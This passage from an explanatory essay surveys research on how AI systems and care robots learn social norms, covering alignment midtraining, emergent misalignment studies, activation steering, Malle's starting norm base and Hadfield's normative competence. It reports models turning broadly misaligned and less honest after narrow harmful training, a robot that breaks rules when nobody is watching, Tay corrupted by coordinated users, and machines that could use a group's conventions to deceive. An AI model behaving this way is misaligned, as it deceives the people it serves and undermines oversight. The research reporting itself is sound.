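OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports much weaker effects. One model was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, another on the same number about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither set. All three were then trained on mathematics, coding and similar tasks. They differed as expected on questions that resembled the documents. In most tests of conversation, however, the two models trained on these documents behaved about equally well, and both did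 at least as well as the third. In tests that required carrying out tasks, the three did not differ significantly on average.

OpenAI and Anthropic may have reached different results because they used different documents. OpenAI's were fictional scenarios about AIs, while Anthropic's also explained the values themselves. OpenAI also left out the safety training that would otherwise follow, to isolate the documents' effect.

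OpenAI hypothesises that reading about misbehaviour, whether or not the AI in the document resists it, may make the subject more salient, so that the model later needs fewer examples to learn to behave well. Even documents that described the wrong behaviour would then help, so the effect would be closer to improving how the model learns than to reusing what the documents say. The experiment was not designed to test this hypothesis.

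### When one lesson changes many norms

Sparkman and Weber found that when people learned how common one opinion was, they slightly changed their estimates for related opinions. In language models, a change can spread much further. Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment.

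*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7% after the model was trained on risky financial advice. Its score on a separate test of honesty also fell, from 56.3% to 46.2%.

The researchers then changed the model's internal activity in a direction that had corresponded to honesty before the harmful training. This raised the honesty score to between 75% and 79%, depending on the method, which was higher than before the training. It also cut the rate of misaligned answers to between 21% and 24%. Since a change aimed at honesty also partly corrected other behaviour, the result suggests that the model's norms are linked.

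The harmful training may have changed something general that many norms depend on, such as how far the model behaves like a responsible assistant. In that case, these links need not form a network in which one norm leads to the next. If they did form such a network, the norms closest to the training should change most, whereas a common cause should change all the norms that depend on it, including those that barely resemble the training.

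Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment varied across questions. The model's internal activity before the narrow training helped predict how well aligned its answer to each question would be afterwards. The training also shifted that activity in similar ways for the training questions and the test questions. What a model has already learned therefore seems to influence which answers new training affects. This is consistent with both explanations, because some answers may depend on the common cause more than others.

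Good behaviour learned in one area can also carry over to others. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that rewarding models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved their results on dozens of tests, including in areas the training had not covered.

These studies show that training on some norms can change a model's behaviour on others, but they measure how far the change spreads, not how quickly the model learns. Also, the models had already learned most of the norms tested, such as honesty. A general tendency to behave well might make a machine more careful with the residents' snacks, but the machine would still have to learn that the cups determine the order.

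Emergent misalignment could nevertheless be used to test learning speed. A researcher could copy a model that the same narrow training had made both dishonest and careless with private information. She would retrain some copies to be honest and train the others for just as long on a task unrelated to norms. She would then train all the copies to protect private information again and count how many examples each needed. If the honest copies needed fewer, relearning one norm would have made another quicker to relearn.

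## Proposals for giving a machine its first norms

Designers have to choose a machine's first norms before anyone has run these experiments. They can give it the norms of the place where it will work and let it add others, or they can train it to work out any community's norms from behaviour and sanctions. If knowing related norms makes a new one quicker to learn, a large starting stock is useful even when it lacks the norm the machine needs. If practice at working out a community's norms matters more, designers should put their effort into that practice.

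### The case for supplying norms first

In 2019, Malle and colleagues argued for a machine that starts with legal, moral and social norms and can also learn new ones. They considered how a machine could learn norms from scratch and found gaps in every method.

In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine infers what people value by observing their actions and the rewards they receive. Without additions, this method does not distinguish acts that benefit the person from acts that benefit the community. It also ignores roles, so a machine that watched a classroom would conclude that the teacher keeps breaking the pupils' norms.

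A machine could instead try things out and learn from people's approval. But Malle and colleagues don't want machines to experiment on people, and a simulated community for it to practice in may be as hard to build as a machine that has the norms from the start. A machine that learns from sanctions learns a prohibition only when somebody breaks it. People also express disapproval less often in societies where most people comply, which is where one would most want to train a machine. Explicit instruction would help, but people put up few signs and seldom state their norms aloud.

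Learning this way could be slow. Suppose a care home has 40 prohibitions, somebody breaks each of them once every hundred days on average, and a robot learns a prohibition the first time it sees the reaction. After 69 days, the robot will have learned about half of them. It will need 428 days on average to learn them all, because it has to wait until somebody breaks the last few.

Suppose the designers supply 36 of the 40. The robot makes far fewer mistakes in its first year, but it still needs 208 days on average to learn the other four, and each takes as long as it would take a robot with no norms. Malle and colleagues argue for the hybrid because of safety and the scarcity of evidence. Both are good reasons to supply norms, but neither implies that the supplied norms make the remaining ones quicker to learn.

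Part of the 2019 argument is out of date because it relied on the weaknesses of algorithms at the time, which could not make sense of an ordinary scene. A developer who now builds a robot on a language model gets a huge stock of norms with it, whether or not the developer wants them. But the residents of a care home still rarely break their own rules, and they explain them even more rarely.

### From a survey to a working robot

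In 2020, Malle and colleagues described how to build such a machine, using a robot nurse assistant as an example. The designers first define the robot's role and the community it will serve. They then ask members of that community which norms apply in each of the robot's contexts, using the naming and recognition tasks from the scene studies. They also interview the people concerned and read training materials and hospital manuals.

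The results go into a starting norm base, the set of norms a designer gives a machine before it learns from a community. The base is like a cube with contexts along one side, actions along another and the strength of the demand along the third, and each norm fills one cell.

Most combinations of context and action have no norm. With 12 contexts and 100 actions, there are 1,200 combinations. If each context has six prescriptions and five prohibitions, as people typed on average in the scene studies, the norm base covers 132 combinations, or 11%. In each context, the robot treats the other actions as irrelevant, so it has little to check before it acts.

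The robot chooses between conflicting norms by comparing their force. Malle and colleagues suggest treating efficiency as one more norm, with a force of perhaps 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose that announcing oneself before entering a patient's room has a force of 0.6. Walking straight in would violate that norm, while stopping to announce itself would violate only the weaker efficiency norm, so the robot announces itself. It gets no reward for complying, because it could then collect endless rewards just for not crashing into objects.

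The robot then plays a norm-learning game with people from the community. A teacher might tell it that it is at the front desk and that the supervising nurse wants it to take medication to a patient. The robot proposes a series of actions, and the teacher corrects them. Malle and colleagues expect at least three kinds of mistake:

| Mistake | Correction |
|---|---|
| The robot thinks it is in a different context | The teacher names the context and may point out its features |
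| The robot lacks a norm | The teacher adds one, for example that the robot must ask the chief physician before it picks up pain medication |
| The robot gives a norm the wrong force | The teacher says which of two actions matters more |

The game starts as text and later moves to virtual reality. Because nothing real is at stake, the robot can propose forbidden actions and find out that they are forbidden, which it could seldom learn by watching a well-behaved ward. It can also compare different teachers' answers and ask about contradictions. Once the refined base proves reliable and people trust the robot, the designers deploy it, and it keeps learning from the people around it.

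Malle and colleagues wrote that a full test was still to come. Nothing in their design suggests that the robot would learn later norms faster than earlier ones. The base holds separate entries, so filling one does not change the others, unless the designers add a way to use known norms to suggest new ones.

The designers could run the three-group experiment in this game. They would leave ten norms out of the base for the robot to learn, and use a restaurant's norms as the unrelated set. The teachers should say only that a plan was wrong, because a robot that is told the missing norm in words needs just one correction, whatever else it knows.

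In *SONAR*, Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad (2024) describe a working robot that combines supplied norms with learning. Its norms are rules with vague terms, such as a rule to keep an adequate distance in conversation. The robot can adjust the meaning of these terms while running, so it can retain the distance rule while learning that people stand closer together in one society than in another.

People who talked to this robot enjoyed the conversations more, and trusted the robot more, than those who talked to a version with no awareness of norms. That version also never took the initiative, which may explain part of the difference. In simulations, the robot learned to behave adequately in different societies using what Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad call a relatively small amount of data. Showing that its rules made this possible would require running the same simulations with a robot that starts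 without them.

### The case for normative competence

In an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Gillian Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that designers should concentrate on normative competence, mainly because no set of instructions can be complete. Economists have long known this about contracts, because nobody can foresee every situation or say what should happen in each. People fill the gaps with the norms and laws around them, but these also have gaps.

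For example, a retailer might let an AI agent choose suppliers by price, quality and reliability. A supplier's salesperson might then send emails that insult a racial group or a political party. One community might expect the agent to drop the supplier for insulting the racial group but not for insulting the party. Another might think a salesperson's opinions are irrelevant to business, and a third might want the retailer to avoid anybody who makes personal attacks. The designer can't build the right answer into the agent beforehand, because it depends on where the agent is working and may change.

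Hadfield and colleagues formalize the idea. They model an unknown community as having a scheme that classifies actions as permissible or not, and a pattern of sanctions. An agent is competent to within ε if, across a range of such communities, it does at most ε worse than an agent that knew each community's norms from the start. If the only way to learn a rule is to break it, even the best newcomer does somewhat worse than the informed agent, so ε can't be zero.

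How small ε can get depends on what the communities have in common. Hadfield and colleagues hypothesise that human communities share enough structure, such as dense sets of rules and recognisable authorities, to make high competence possible. They also say a machine will need to be able to learn the common properties of sanctioning. Their proposal therefore assumes, without testing it, that experience of some communities helps a machine in the next through procedure and structure rather than the content of old norms.

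Competence also differs from compliance. A competent robot could serve its owner first whenever no resident was looking, because it correctly predicted that nobody would object. Hadfield and colleagues measure compliance by counting all the sanctionable actions, punished or not, that an agent takes beyond those of the community's own members.

Present models are far from competent, since the best of them passed only about half of the café tests in NormGym. *Reading the Room*, a 2026 paper by Andrea Wynn and colleagues, suggests that instead of supplying norms, designers could supply a separate component that edits a model's messages to fit a community's norm. In the study, a small language model joined two others to debate exam questions. The other two shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages followed a hidden norm, such as saying "brimble" instead of "because". Newcomers with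 a record of the last ten debates seldom followed the norm, even when Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, replaced the small one. They did much better with the editing component.

This component contributed the assumption that the community had a norm, along with a way to apply it, but contained none of the 48 norms in the study. It resembles the procedural knowledge of an experienced care worker, who looks for the rules of a house before she knows any of them. The component also let the model process each message a second time, which may explain some of the improvement.

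Hadfield and colleagues propose Model Specification Institutions so that machines don't have to rely on observation alone. Members would be chosen through democratic procedures, somewhat like juries. Each institution would write down a community's norms, produce training examples, and answer machines' questions as they arise. For example, an agent could ask whether to drop a supplier who has insulted a wealthy local resident, and get a human jury's verdict or a prediction of it. This also supplies norms to the machine, but the community keeps them up to date and the machine can consult them when it acts. The approach suits retailers better than care homes, where questions about things like cups are probably too minor for a jury.

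### Constitutions and model specifications

AI companies already write down the first norms they give their language models. Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec for its models. A company can train a model on documents that explain such norms, as Kutasov and colleagues did at Anthropic, or teach it to consult the written norms as it reasons.

These documents differ from a starting norm base in where the norms come from and how specific they are. Malle and colleagues would survey the people a robot will serve and record what those people demand in each room. A company writes its document for all of a model's users, so the document has to consist largely of general principles. Local norms have to reach the model another way, such as through instructions from the business that uses it. A care home could include the cup rule in those instructions, but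 only if someone recognized it as a rule and thought a machine would need to be told.

In *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) argues that static documents such as constitutions are insufficient because a society's shared judgements change. *Reading the Room* makes a similar criticism of training methods whose target is fixed in advance. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) warns that if agents that are blind to norms take over roles people used to fill, they could erode the informal understandings that social order depends on.

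A constitution that doesn't list local norms could still tell the model to respect the reasonable customs of the place where it works. That would give the model a reason to comply with the cup rule once it knew about it, but wouldn't help it discover the rule. Constitutions can therefore help with compliance, but they leave most of the problem of competence unsolved.

### Correcting a wrong first norm

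The trolley calculations showed that a misleading prior slows a learner down, so a machine with a wrong norm may be worse off than one with none. In NormGym, GPT-5.6 Sol kept a false rule despite a long run of contrary evidence, though it had formed that rule itself rather than received it from a designer.

Wrong prohibitions are probably harder to correct than wrong prescriptions. If a robot wrongly believes it must greet every resident loudly, the residents will soon frown at it. If it wrongly believes it must never enter the garden, it stays indoors, and the residents don't object because they don't know why. They might have liked its company in the garden, but the robot never does anything that would prompt them to say so.

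The norm-learning game is Malle and colleagues' best reply to this objection. Because the robot stores its norms explicitly, a teacher can find a wrong one and change it before the robot meets residents. The game reveals only mistakes that affect the plans the robot proposes, so the designers would have to set tasks that lead into the garden. Malle and colleagues also want machines to ask for advice, which would help with prohibitions that nobody thinks to question.

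Designers can also decide how firmly a machine holds its first norms. Suppose it treats the norm of greeting people loudly as if ten people had already voted on it, nine in favour. In a home where everybody naps after lunch, all the teachers vote against. After nine such votes, support drops to 9 out of 19, just under half, and the machine gives up the norm. If it had started with a hundred votes, ninety in favour, it would have taken 81 votes against to make it give up the norm.

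### Whose norms the machine starts with

Any starting set of norms favours the people whose answers went into it. The 2020 paper demonstrates the naming task with 80 people recruited online, whose answers might not match those of the patients and nurses in a particular hospital. If a manufacturer surveyed people in one country and sold the same robot in ten countries, people in the other nine would have to correct its norms.

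Malle and colleagues avoid much of this by choosing the teachers from the community where the robot will work. This costs money in every new place, and a survey can still overlook minorities. Suppose six of a home's thirty residents expect staff to knock and then wait for an answer. If the base includes only norms that at least a quarter of residents mention, it will leave this one out, even if all six mention it. Malle and colleagues' definition ties every norm to a community, so the designers could store this one as a norm of those six people, but they would first have to notice that the six form a group.

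Learning from sanctions doesn't remove the bias either. A machine that starts without norms learns most from the people who complain most, so it learns very little from a frail resident who can't speak up. The institutions that Hadfield and colleagues propose could help if their selection procedures gave such people a voice.

### Bad teachers

A machine that learns readily from whoever sanctions it will also learn from people who want to corrupt it. In 2016, users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay got it to post offensive messages within a day. Malle and colleagues mention Tay in their 2019 paper and note that children have bad teachers too. They trust communities to make up for bad teachers and to correct individual machines.

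This works if bad teachers are few and act separately. If one teacher in ten gives false answers and a machine follows the majority of five teachers chosen at random, it accepts a false answer less than 1% of the time. Tay's users acted together, whereas a child rarely meets a crowd of strangers who have agreed to mislead her. Software also spreads mistakes in a way children don't, because a company can copy one badly taught model to thousands of machines.

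Holding first norms firmly protects a machine from bad teachers but also slows correction by honest ones. The machine that gave up its loud greeting after nine votes would just as easily give up a norm against reading residents' letters if nine pranksters voted against it. A designer could therefore make the machine hold norms against harm firmly and conventions loosely. The designer would have to decide in advance which norms are which, so even a machine built mainly to learn needs some supplied norms.

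Current models can pick up bad habits even when nobody is trying to teach them. In another experiment in *Reading the Room*, members of the debating group had personal quirks that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these along with the norm, and the models that followed the norm best also copied the most quirks. The researchers then limited messages to 200 words and gave the members long-winded quirks, such as writing a sonnet before answering, so that copying them left less room for the answer. Children copy pointless actions less when copying has a drawback, but the language models mostly kept copying, and both their accuracy and their compliance with the real norm fell steeply.

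A more competent machine would make fewer such errors. But according to the paper's ethics statement, a machine that smoothly adopts a group's conventions could also use them to deceive or manipulate the group's members.

Hadfield and colleagues' account of how communities overlap suggests a limit on what any group can teach a machine. A religious group in the United States may shun members who dress immodestly, but it may not physically abuse children, because federal and state institutions decide how far its rules extend. A machine could likewise learn from local sanctions only within the limits set by wider institutions. It would learn from the residents how they queue, but it would still serve a resident of another race even if they frowned at it for doing so.
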